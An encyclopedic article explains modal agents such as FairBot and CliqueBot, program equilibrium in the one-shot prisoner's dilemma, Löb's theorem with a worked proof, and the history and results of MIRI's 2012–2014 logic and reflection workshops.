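# Modal agents, robust cooperation and the MIRI workshops of 2012 to 2014

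## Programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma

Modal agents are programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma by proving theorems about their opponent's source code. Mathematicians and programmers worked out most of the theory between 2012 and 2014 at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the safety of advanced AI. The two best-known programs, FairBot and PrudentBot, cooperate with each other even if different people wrote them in different programming languages, and neither cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Their design draws on two older subjects: the game theory of players who can see how their opponent thinks, which goes back to the 1980s, and provability logic, the branch of mathematical logic that deals with what a formal system can prove about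 its own proofs.

### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without knowing what the other will choose. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these payoffs, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets one point more by defecting in either case, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

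When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated and the players do not know how many rounds remain, a player can punish a defection in a later round, and cooperation can be an equilibrium. A single round allows no such punishment. Some writers have still defended cooperation in the one-shot game, arguing that two equally rational players must reason their way to the same choice. Howard wanted to see how that argument would apply to computer programs instead of rational people.

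### Swapping source code

Howard imagined a tournament of masked players who cannot recognise individual opponents but receive each opponent's program as data before moving. The idea came from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numerical codes for their programs) written on their foreheads. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this arrangement a source-code swap in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two people each submit a program, each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs C or D, and the table gives the payoffs. X(Y) denotes the output of program X when its input is the code of Y, so a match between X and Y consists of the two outputs X(Y) and Y(X).

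The dominance argument for defection compares a player's two actions while holding the opponent's action fixed. When players choose programs that can read each other's code, the opponent's action may depend on which program a player chose. Replacing a cooperative program with one that defects may therefore change what the other program does, so the dominance argument no longer shows that defecting is better.

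Tennenholtz (2004) defined the solution concept in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player submits a program as their move, so neither player could raise their expected payoff by changing only their own program. Every program has to stop and produce an action, and Tennenholtz ensured this by using a programming language without loops.

Three very short programs will serve as test cases from here on.

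```
CooperateBot(X):
    return C

DefectBot(X):
    return D

CliqueBot(X):
    if X = CliqueBot then return C
    else return D
```

The test in CliqueBot compares two texts character by character. Suppose Row has submitted CliqueBot. If Column submits the same text, both programs find a match, both cooperate, and Column gets 2. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects, and nobody can get more than 1 against a defector. Column therefore has no reason to switch, and by symmetry neither has Row. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. (Two DefectBots form one as well, so the source-code swap makes cooperation stable without making it inevitable.)

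Howard illustrated the advantage with a small tournament in which five copies of DefectBot and five of CliqueBot each play every other program once. A DefectBot gets 1 point from each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 2 points from each of the four other CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating with an opponent that defects against it. In symbols, an agent X is unexploitable if no Y gives both Y(X) = D and X(Y) = C. CliqueBot meets this definition because it cooperates only with its own copy, and the copy cooperates back. DefectBot meets it because it never cooperates, while CooperateBot fails because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

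Several people found CliqueBot independently. Howard called it MIRROR, and learned just before the paper was printed that Preston McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard wrote the program in BASIC, while McAfee found a formula in the language of recursion theory, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) recount in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Tennenholtz contributed the general concept and a theorem about all finite games.

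Under this "folk theorem", program equilibria can sustain a set of payoffs if and only if the players could produce it with some choice of strategies, including randomised ones, and it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player (1 in the table above). The proof generalises CliqueBot. Each program plays its part in a chosen outcome if all the submitted texts match, and otherwise plays whatever holds the deviating player to that lowest payoff.

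### How a program recognises its own text

CliqueBot has to compare its input with its own source code, and it is not obvious where it gets that code from. It cannot simply contain a full copy, because a program always has more symbols than any text stored inside it, as Rubinstein (1998) points out in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*.

A program can avoid this problem by storing part of its text once and using it twice. Howard's BASIC program has 37 lines. The first 18 are instructions, the next 18 repeat those instructions as data, and the last line reads END. The program first checks that the opponent's first 18 lines match the data, then that the opponent's next 18 lines match the same data with the word DATA in front of each line. An opponent that passes both checks and finishes with END has exactly the same text as the program.

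A quine is a program that can reproduce its own text. LaVictoire and colleagues use "quining" loosely for any similar trick, which they also need for agents much more sophisticated than CliqueBot.

### One extra space

Inserting a space into one instruction of Howard's program and changing the matching line of data produces a new program that works as well as the old one and cooperates with its own copies. When the two versions meet, each finds a mismatch, both defect, and each player gets 1. This pair is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by submitting the other's text instead.

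Howard thought that cooperating with a wider range of opponents, without becoming easy to exploit, was a real problem. Other trivial differences between programs also prevent cooperation. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". Both programs defect because their texts differ, even though their logic is the same. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Tennenholtz's theorem has the same weakness because its proof relies on the same comparison of texts, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

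If the players can talk beforehand, they can agree on the exact text of CliqueBot, and their programs will cooperate. But this requires coordination beyond exchanging source code, and two people who write their programs years apart will not have agreed on a text.

Howard also considered a more philosophical complaint, that two copies of one program are really one player and so face no dilemma. One reply is that a program could compare only the subroutine that handles the prisoner's dilemma, so that two otherwise very different programs would still cooperate. Another is that one could write a pair of programs, P and Q, each of which recognises the other and not itself. Both replies answer the complaint about identity but do little for the brittleness, since the subroutines still have to match exactly and whoever writes P still has to know about Q.

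The same goes for giving CliqueBot a list of acceptable partners, since somebody has to think of every partner in advance. A more ambitious repair would test whether the two programs behave alike, even if their code differs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) consider this in *Program equilibrium* and point out that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. Sameness is arguably the wrong test anyway, because a player wants to know whether the opponent will cooperate, and many programs that behave quite differently from the player's own might do so.

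### Why running the opponent does not work

The obvious way to find out what the opponent will do is to run it. A program that does this gives the opponent its own source code as input and copies the resulting action. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, and extra spaces in the opponent's code don't change its choice.

A program that runs its opponent's code and copies the resulting action never finishes when it plays a copy of itself. The first program runs the second, which has to run the first to produce an action, which has to run the second, and so on. Each level waits for the one below, so neither program makes a move. Programs that run the opponent and then choose the best response to its action get stuck in the same loop.

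Howard tried a cut-off. Let the program simulate its opponent for at most N steps, copy the opponent's action if one has appeared by then, and otherwise defect. A program with a large N can predict a program with a small one. Two programs with the same N cannot predict each other, because a program that spends N steps on simulation needs more than N steps in total. Each gives up on the other and both defect. Raising N only produces a hierarchy with no top, in which every program has some superior that can forecast its moves. (A bit of randomness does better: Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a program that breaks the loop by cooperating outright with a small probability before it runs anything.)

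If both players follow the rule "cooperate exactly when the other cooperates", both mutual cooperation and mutual defection fit the rule, so it doesn't determine which will happen. Van der Hoek and colleagues look for outcomes that are consistent with every player's conditions. LaVictoire and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several such outcomes or none, so the approach doesn't provide an algorithm that a player could submit.

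### Proving instead of running

One can often tell what a program will do without running it. A program that counts to a trillion trillion and then cooperates would take ages to finish, but a short argument from its code shows that it will cooperate. The MIRI researchers based their agents on such arguments. They needed a fixed formal system to define which arguments count, and they chose Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA has axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication, and proof by induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas that a computer can check line by line.

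PA's statements are only about numbers, so programs must be encoded as numbers before PA can be used to reason about them. A Gödel numbering does this by assigning a number to every formula, proof and program. "X outputs C on input Y" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, which PA may or may not be able to prove. Barasz and colleagues treat the agent itself as an arithmetical formula with one blank. X(Y) is the statement formed by putting the Gödel number of Y in the blank of X. X cooperates with Y if this statement is true of the natural numbers and defects if it is false. CooperateBot can be the formula "n = n", which holds for every n, and DefectBot can be its negation.

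Arithmetic also allows self-reference. By the diagonal lemma, for any property of numbers that can be expressed in arithmetic, there is a statement S such that PA proves S equivalent to the claim that S's own code number has the property. Kleene's recursion theorem provides similar self-reference for programs, so an agent's definition can mention the agent's own code without circularity, as Howard's 37-line program did.

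Proofs also have code numbers, so "PA proves φ" is itself a claim about numbers, namely that some number is the code of a PA proof of φ. Logicians write this claim as □φ and read the box as "it is provable in PA that". Whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because PA can verify, step by step, that a particular number is the code of a proof of φ.

When PA has no proof of a statement, it may be unable to prove that no proof exists. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ is the claim that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ is the claim that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove ¬□⊥.

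PA easily proves that DefectBot defects against every X, but it cannot prove that there is no proof of DefectBot's cooperation, in symbols ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C]. A contradiction implies everything, so if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. Therefore, if even one statement has no proof in PA, PA is consistent. PA can prove this implication, so if it also proved that some particular statement has no proof, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. For the same reason, PA cannot prove that "2 + 2 = 5" has no proof. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* draws that conclusion from Löb's theorem, which is also used to show that FairBot cooperates with itself.

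The cure is to add the missing assumption. PA+1 is PA together with the axiom ¬□⊥. It can reason as follows:

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects against X.
2. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates with X, PA would prove a contradiction.
3. By the new axiom, PA proves no contradiction.
4. So PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates with X.

By Gödel's theorem, PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either. Adding its consistency as an axiom gives PA+2. In general, PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent, written ¬□…□⊥ with n+1 boxes. For example, PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes the axiom ¬□⊥, or equivalently, when PA proves □⊥. The consistency of PA+1 is therefore ¬□□⊥.

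This matters for any agent that cooperates when it finds a suitable proof in PA and defects when there is none. Predicting that such an agent will defect requires proving that no such proof exists, which PA cannot do for any statement. Oesterheld explains that if PA were inconsistent, these agents would find a proof of whatever they were looking for and would always cooperate. PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent, so it can prove, for example, that an agent which searches for a PA proof of its opponent's cooperation will defect against DefectBot. Other matches need a higher level of the tower, but for every pair of agents that LaVictoire and colleagues define, some PA+n proves what each does against the other.

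## The MIRI workshops of 2012 to 2014 and the papers they produced

In November 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google spent a week together trying to give a formal system a way to express whether its own statements are true. The week went so well that MIRI held six more meetings over the next eighteen months and called the series the Workshops on Logic, Probability, and Reflection. The theory of modal agents took shape at the April 2013 workshop, and all four are among the six people who wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

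### Why MIRI held workshops

Until early 2013 MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, and for years it had put most of its effort into outreach, especially its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In a strategy post that April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would turn to mathematical research on "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that keeps humane values as it improves itself. It divided the open questions into philosophy problems, which nobody could yet state precisely, and maths problems, which a mathematician could work on without caring about AI. It hoped to turn the philosophy problems into maths problems over time. One of its examples of such a change was Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, which it saw as a precise version of "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's name for the argument that equally rational players should cooperate.

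Some of the reasons were practical. MIRI found good philosophical work hard to buy, and it noticed that mathematicians responded quickly to a clear statement. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Small workshops were also cheap, with four to eight people and a planned budget of about $5,000 per workshop. This would let MIRI try out different researchers and formats before committing to salaries. According to its *2013 in Review*, MIRI wanted to find people to hire, introduce more researchers to its problems, and make progress on the problems themselves.

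In October 2013 Yudkowsky and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, discussed the workshops with three critical outsiders: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, both then at Stanford. In the edited transcript that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky described the workshops as a tactic for gathering people who could do the research. He had little hope of handing finished safety results to an unrelated AI project decades later. Muehlhauser gave other reasons, including that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers than strategic problems did, and that these people might then think about strategy too.

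They disagreed about how much preparation an outside researcher needs. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that academics could formalise a problem themselves once they understood a description in plain English, as MIRI (2014) recorded in a summary that all five approved. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to sharpen a problem until it was 50 or even 80 per cent solved before anyone else could take it up. That view helps explain why the workshops spent so much time on toy problems, including the prisoner's dilemma. (The larger argument, about whether this kind of research was worth doing, belongs with the discussion of real AI systems.)

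### Seven meetings in eighteen months

Six of the workshops took place in Berkeley. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, hosted the other in November 2013.

| Dates | People | Subject | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | 4 | Probability and self-reference | Probabilistic truth predicate |
| 3–24 April 2013 | 12 | Several open problems at once | Robust cooperation; tiling agents; a better version of the November result |
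| 8–14 July 2013 | 8 | Löbian obstacle; probabilities for mathematical statements | A limit on learning mathematical statements from examples |
| 7–13 September 2013 | 11 | Decision theory | Extensions of robust cooperation; new toy problems |
| 23–29 November 2013 | 11 | Reflective agents; probabilistic logic | Partial results, developed further in December |
| 14–20 December 2013 | 13 | Löbian obstacle; probabilistic logic | Seven short reports |
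| 3–11 May 2014 | 9 | Decision theory; tiling agents | Further technical reports |

Each of the 2013 workshops opened with a day or two of tutorials on the workshop's problems, and some visitors came only for the first day. One of them, the mathematician Nik Weaver, gave a tutorial in December on a paper written in reply to MIRI's work on tiling agents, according to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

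MIRI's records conflict on who attended the April 2013 workshop. In March, MIRI announced a workshop in two parts. The four November participants and eight newcomers were to meet from 3 to 11 April, and the original four were then to continue alone until the 24th. The newcomers were Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey from Oxford, Benja Fallenstein from Vienna, Patrick LaVictoire from Wisconsin, Steinhardt and Jacob Taylor from Stanford, and Andrew Critch and Qiaochu Yuan from Berkeley. But MIRI's *Research Workshops* page lists the April event as a "3rd Workshop" with eight participants, and its title and participant list are those of the July workshop.

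The March announcement is much more likely to be right, at least about who attended. It lists all six people who wrote the robust cooperation paper, in which they thank MIRI for its hospitality in April, while the list on the workshop page omits Bárász, Christiano and LaVictoire. When MIRI advertised the July meeting, it also called April the second workshop and counted 12 participants "coming in and out". Five people, rather than the planned four, stayed for the full three weeks.

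The 2013 workshops drew 35 researchers in total, not counting seven first-day visitors. Most were graduate students, postdocs or independent researchers under 30. Fifteen had a doctorate, nine of them in mathematics, and only three held a faculty post. MIRI put an application form online in June and had 227 serious applications by the end of the year. MIRI considered 60 of them promising, and 23 of those applicants attended a workshop. About half of the 23 were people MIRI had hardly known before.

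The workshops were a good way to recruit. MIRI expected to hire two of the 2013 participants early the next year, and by May 2015 Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Nate Soares were all on its staff. Soares had been a programmer at Google and had prepared for his first workshop with textbooks from MIRI's reading list. But the other newcomers did less independent work afterwards than MIRI had hoped. MIRI concluded that it needed more experienced participants, and that many good researchers found its problems too informal or too badly explained to be worth the effort.

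### A probabilistic truth predicate

The November 2012 group started from Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no consistent language rich enough for arithmetic can contain its own truth predicate. A truth predicate is a formula that holds of a sentence's code number exactly when the sentence is true. If the language contained one, the diagonal lemma would provide a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true", and G would be true exactly when it was not.

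Logicians usually either discuss truth from a second, richer language or accept that sentences like G are neither true nor false. In an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, Christiano and the others argue that the latter approach leaves far too much undefined, including many sentences that aren't paradoxical. They replaced truth with probability. Their function P gives every sentence a probability and obeys the usual laws, such as P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). The language also has a symbol for P, so its sentences can be about their own probabilities.

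P should represent its own values, but only to within an arbitrarily small error. If P(φ) lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, then P must assign probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b".

Now take a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.5":

1. If P(G) were less than 0.5, P would be certain of this. But this is just what G claims, so P(G) would be 1.
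2. If P(G) were more than 0.5, P would be certain of that, and hence certain that G is false. So P(G) would be 0.
3. That leaves P(G) = 0.5. Every interval around 0.5 contains numbers on both sides, so P never has to be certain which side P(G) is on, and no contradiction follows.

The group proved that some assignment of probabilities meets this condition for every sentence at once. In the later conversation with Karnofsky's group, Yudkowsky explained that Christiano took the result to mean that the impossibility of defining truth comes from demanding infinite precision.

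They also applied the method to set theory, where the rule that every property defines a set normally leads to a contradiction. By using probabilities instead of truth values, they could keep the rule and still do ordinary mathematics. MIRI hoped that a similar approach would get around Löb's theorem, though nobody had tried it yet.

### Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

Suppose a program improves itself by writing a better version and handing control to it, but only if it can prove that the new version is safe. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews* gives the everyday example of software that analyses an update before installing it. The reviewer notes that Gödel's theorems seem to be an obstacle if the program must check proofs in the same logic that was used to prove its own correctness.

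Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had worked on the difficulty in the summer of 2009. Yudkowsky brought a draft about it to the April 2013 workshop, rewrote much of it in light of what happened there, and published it with Herreshoff that June. They called an agent "tiling" if it can keep building successors that reason the way it does, like identical tiles laid side by side.

Say that the old program and the new one both reason in PA. The old program would like to argue as follows:

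1. The new program takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever PA proves is true.
3. So every action the new program takes will be safe.

The old program has to establish the second step inside PA, which means proving □φ → φ for every φ of the form "this action is safe". But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ only if it can prove φ. The old program can therefore trust a proof of φ only when it could have proved φ itself, a limitation known as the Löbian obstacle. If it could work out in advance that each of its successor's actions was safe, it would have little need for a smarter successor.

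Starting with a stronger system allows a limited number of handovers. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can trust a successor that reasons in PA, at least about claims like "nothing unsafe ever happens". If such a claim were false, there would be a counterexample that could be checked in PA, so a PA proof of the claim would make PA inconsistent, and PA+1 has an axiom that rules this out. An agent starting at PA+10 can hand over ten times this way, each time to a successor one step weaker. The final successor reasons in PA and can't approve another agent like itself.

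The April participants also worked on Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism approach, which replaces the fixed number of remaining steps with an unspecified number.

Yudkowsky told Karnofsky's group that this obstacle might have a simple solution nobody had thought of, or that a real AI design might avoid it. He valued the problem because it was "crisp enough that other people can work on" it, and he had found very few like that.

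### Assigning probabilities to mathematics

A mathematician can reasonably be 90 per cent sure of a conjecture. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, had proposed a way to assign such probabilities. A random process picks sentences one at a time, favouring short ones, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those it has already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ends up keeping it.

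The July 2013 workshop, which Demski attended, produced a negative result about learning from examples. A Π₁ statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, has the form "every number passes a certain check". A Π₂ statement has the form "for every m there is an n such that m and n together pass the check". The twin prime conjecture is a Π₂ statement, since it means that there is always a larger pair of primes two apart. The participants proved that a system which learns to be certain of all the true Π₁ statements as it sees more cases may give some true Π₂ statements a probability that falls to zero. MIRI thought the week had produced less progress per day than the April workshop.

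*Results from MIRI's December workshop* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes another fault in Demski's proposal, found at that workshop. Suppose you learn that a property Q holds for exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10^100. Consider a number in that range that has a short formula but that nobody can compute in practice, such as the last hundred digits of the whole part of 7^7^7^7 × π. You would surely give Q a probability of 0.9 for this number, but Demski's method gives about 0.5. Because the formula is short, the method is likely to decide whether Q holds for this number early on, when it has settled little else and either answer is still possible.

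Christiano had brought this problem to the workshop, and Jeremy Hahn of Harvard wrote it up. A participant explained in the comments on *Results from MIRI's December workshop* that existing methods could already infer "90 per cent" from a long run of cases, and that the difficulty was in applying a known percentage to one particular number. Another reader objected that the write-up had miscalculated, because it updated each random choice separately when it should have thrown out whole assignments that didn't fit the evidence. The writer admitted there might be a mistake, "given how rushed I was writing it", and gave a second example. One commenter found the example clarifying but still wasn't sure the problem was serious, and argued that the write-up had considered too narrow a set of theories.

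### Decision theory in September, quick reports in December

The September 2013 workshop was the only one that year devoted to decision theory. Christiano, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky attended, as did several people who had worked on the subject outside universities, including Wei Dai, Gary Drescher and Vladimir Slepnev. They extended the robust cooperation results and tried to formalise updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. They also tried to state other decision theory questions precisely enough to solve, and invented puzzles such as the "Ultimate Newcomb's Problem", a variation on Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put money in a box depending on what it predicted you would choose.

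Little of this was published quickly. MIRI was still describing the September results as "being written up in various forms" on a page where it added events as late as 2018. Even the successful papers were slow to produce. The one on tiling agents took about two months of researchers' time. To speed up the writing, MIRI tried having Yudkowsky post rough descriptions of problems to a Facebook group. Robby Bensinger and others then turned these descriptions into readable articles.

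In December the participants tried writing up their results during the workshop and in the days just after it. MIRI (2013) had announced the meeting in July, and the participants included the mathematicians John Baez and Will Sawin. It produced seven reports, each by one author. Hahn's dealt with the percentages. Four of the others were about agents that trust their successors:

- Yudkowsky described the procrastination paradox. An agent has to press a button at some point, and it fully trusts its successors to do so. At every step it can leave the job to the next agent, and the button never gets pressed.
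- Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Unlike the tower from PA+10 down to PA, this sequence never runs out.
- Fallenstein also showed how the strength of an agent's theory still declines in one version of parametric polymorphism.
- In a third report, Fallenstein applied the tiling framework to the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent that reasons by proof about its own choices may take a $5 note over a $10 one.

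Soares and Nisan Stiennon, a Stanford mathematician, wrote the remaining two, *Fallenstein's Monster* and *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that MIRI ran, doubted that a descending sequence of theories could be useful. If each theory fully trusts the next, the first already proves everything that the later ones do, so an agent would have no reason to use a later one. Fallenstein agreed about the first theory but replied that, by the same reasoning, nobody should ever use PA, since any sound theory becomes stronger when one adds the axiom that it is consistent. The later theories are useful because an agent using the first theory can approve a successor that uses the second, but not one that uses the first. The commenter also spotted an unstated assumption in Yudkowsky's report, and Fallenstein conceded the point.

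Publishing quickly evidently let some errors through, but it also brought corrections within days. Much less is on record about the September results, which had no such write-ups.

MIRI invited only workshop veterans to the last of the seven workshops, in May 2014 (MIRI, 2014). Six of the nine participants had together written the robust cooperation paper, and the other three were Soares, Stiennon and Yuan. Yudkowsky attended all seven workshops.

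### How the robust cooperation paper came about

The proof that FairBot cooperates with itself is older than the workshops. In March 2010 MIRI held a meeting on decision theory with Yudkowsky, Dai, Drescher, Armstrong and about a dozen others, some of whom kept in touch through a mailing list. MIRI credits the list with much of the later progress in the field, most of it by people who didn't work for MIRI. One of them, Slepnev, proved the FairBot result in a draft called *Self-referential algorithms for cooperation in one-shot games*, which was still unpublished at the time of the workshops. Barasz and colleagues reproduced the proof with Slepnev's permission.

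LaVictoire had been working on similar agents and had described one, Masquerade, in a series of LessWrong posts. In April 2013 the workshop participants rebuilt this work using provability logic. MIRI counted the project among the three that made the most progress that month. The US National Science Foundation paid for part of LaVictoire's time.

The group released a preprint in June 2013 and revised it after comments from LessWrong readers. That October, Yudkowsky gave a talk at MIT on both robust cooperation and tiling agents. The version the group posted to the arXiv preprint server in January 2014 lists the six names alphabetically, so Barasz comes first. Two of the six had written a program to check the results.

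Later in 2014 they presented the work at a workshop of AAAI-14, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, as *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. This time LaVictoire was listed first and Fallenstein second, so the research appears in the literature under two titles and two lead authors. MIRI had been citing the preprint as "LaVictoire et al." since 2013.

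## FairBot: how Löb's theorem makes two programs cooperate

FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, proposed the algorithm there in 2010, as Barasz and colleagues mentioned when they announced their own preprint on the same forum. In pseudocode:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves that X(FairBot) = C then return C
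    else return D
```

FairBot's definition mentions FairBot, which the diagonal lemma allows, just as it does for CliqueBot. A program that followed the definition literally would search forever whenever no proof exists. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore imagine an agent with access to an oracle, a device that always correctly determines whether PA proves a given statement. Slepnev's original version instead searched only for proofs up to a fixed length. Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that such programs still cooperate with each other if the limit is large enough.

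PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it, which some people regard as a fault. FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 can prove that it does. FairBot also defects against CliqueBot, because PA can verify that FairBot's text differs from CliqueBot's and that CliqueBot will therefore defect.

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves about the numbers is true. If FairBot cooperates with a program X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so by soundness X does cooperate. For opponents that always stop and give an answer, it is enough that PA is consistent. If such an opponent defected, there would be a PA proof of this that traces the computation step by step, and a proof that the opponent cooperates would contradict it.

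### Two outcomes that both look consistent

Suppose two FairBots play each other. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first". By FairBot's definition, A is equivalent to □B, and B to □A. Two outcomes seem to fit these rules. Either both programs find their proofs and cooperate, or neither finds a proof and both defect.

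Most people who think about this for a few minutes expect defection. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe putting the question to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, using a FairBot with a limit on proof length that they call DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"). After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent guessed that the proof search would run out and the program would defect.

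The usual reason is a regress. Proving that the first program cooperates seems to require proving that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on forever, which no finite proof could do. FairBot's choice does not depend on any simpler version of itself, so people who look for a simpler case to start from, as one might in a repeated game, won't find one. Others wrongly decide that both outcomes are possible, but PA either has a proof of A or it doesn't, and the players can't affect which.

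"FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is true if and only if PA proves it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about such a sentence, one equivalent to the claim that PA proves it. (Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the claim that it has *no* proof, and PA can neither prove nor refute it.) It was not obvious whether Henkin's sentence was provable and therefore true, or unprovable and therefore false.

Löb showed that H is provable in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). He had presented the substance of the argument the year before at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam. An earlier version of the paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the more general result now called Löb's theorem.

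### What the theorem rules out

Löb's theorem applies to every statement φ in the language of PA:

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

"PA proves φ" is a claim made about PA from outside it, while □φ is the formula inside PA that expresses this claim. PA proves that Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to □H, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA can prove □φ → φ only in the trivial case where it already proves φ. The theorem is surprising because □φ → φ just means "if φ is provable, then φ is true", which most mathematicians believe of every φ.

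Yudkowsky (2020), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, illustrates the theorem with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who found a PA proof of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" could turn it into a proof of the conjecture.

A reader of *Intuitive cooperation*, which retells the FairBot results as a story, found Löb's theorem unfair. The reader was confident that they would never tell anyone that 2 + 2 = 3, so they felt safe promising "if I tell you that 2 + 2 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 3", and asked why that should count as having said it. Another commenter replied that people can contradict themselves without going on to assert everything else. If PA proved a contradiction, it would prove every statement, so to prove that "2 + 2 = 3" has no proof, PA would have to prove its own consistency.

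Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's, as commenters on *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* worked out. If φ is the contradiction ⊥, then □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing ¬□⊥, "PA is consistent". By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this, it would prove ⊥.

### Proving Löb's theorem

The proof uses three facts about provability in PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb formulated them by modifying a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced in 1939.

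- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. PA can check any particular proof line by line.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If PA has a proof of "φ implies ψ" and a proof of φ, then putting them together gives a proof of ψ, and PA can prove that this works.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ. PA can prove, for every φ, that any proof of φ could itself be checked in PA.

It also uses a self-referential sentence. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L for which PA proves

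L ↔ (□L → φ).

In words, L is equivalent to "if PA proves this sentence, then φ". Constructing L doesn't require any assumption about whether it is true or provable.

Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. PA then proves each of the following lines.

1. L → (□L → φ). If L is true, then φ follows from the provability of L. This is half of the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). PA has just proved line 1, so it can prove that line 1 is provable.
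3. □L → □(□L → φ). If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then φ", because one can attach the proof of line 1 to the proof of L.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). If L is provable, and it is also provable that L is provable, then φ is provable. This combines two proofs in the same way.
5. □L → □□L. If L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable.
6. □L → □φ. By lines 4 and 5, if L is provable, then φ is provable.
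7. □φ → φ. If φ is provable, then φ is true. This is the assumption.
8. □L → φ. By lines 6 and 7, if L is provable, then φ is true.
9. L. Line 8 is exactly the condition to which L is equivalent, so PA has now proved L.
10. □L. PA has a proof of L, so it can prove that L is provable.
11. φ. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

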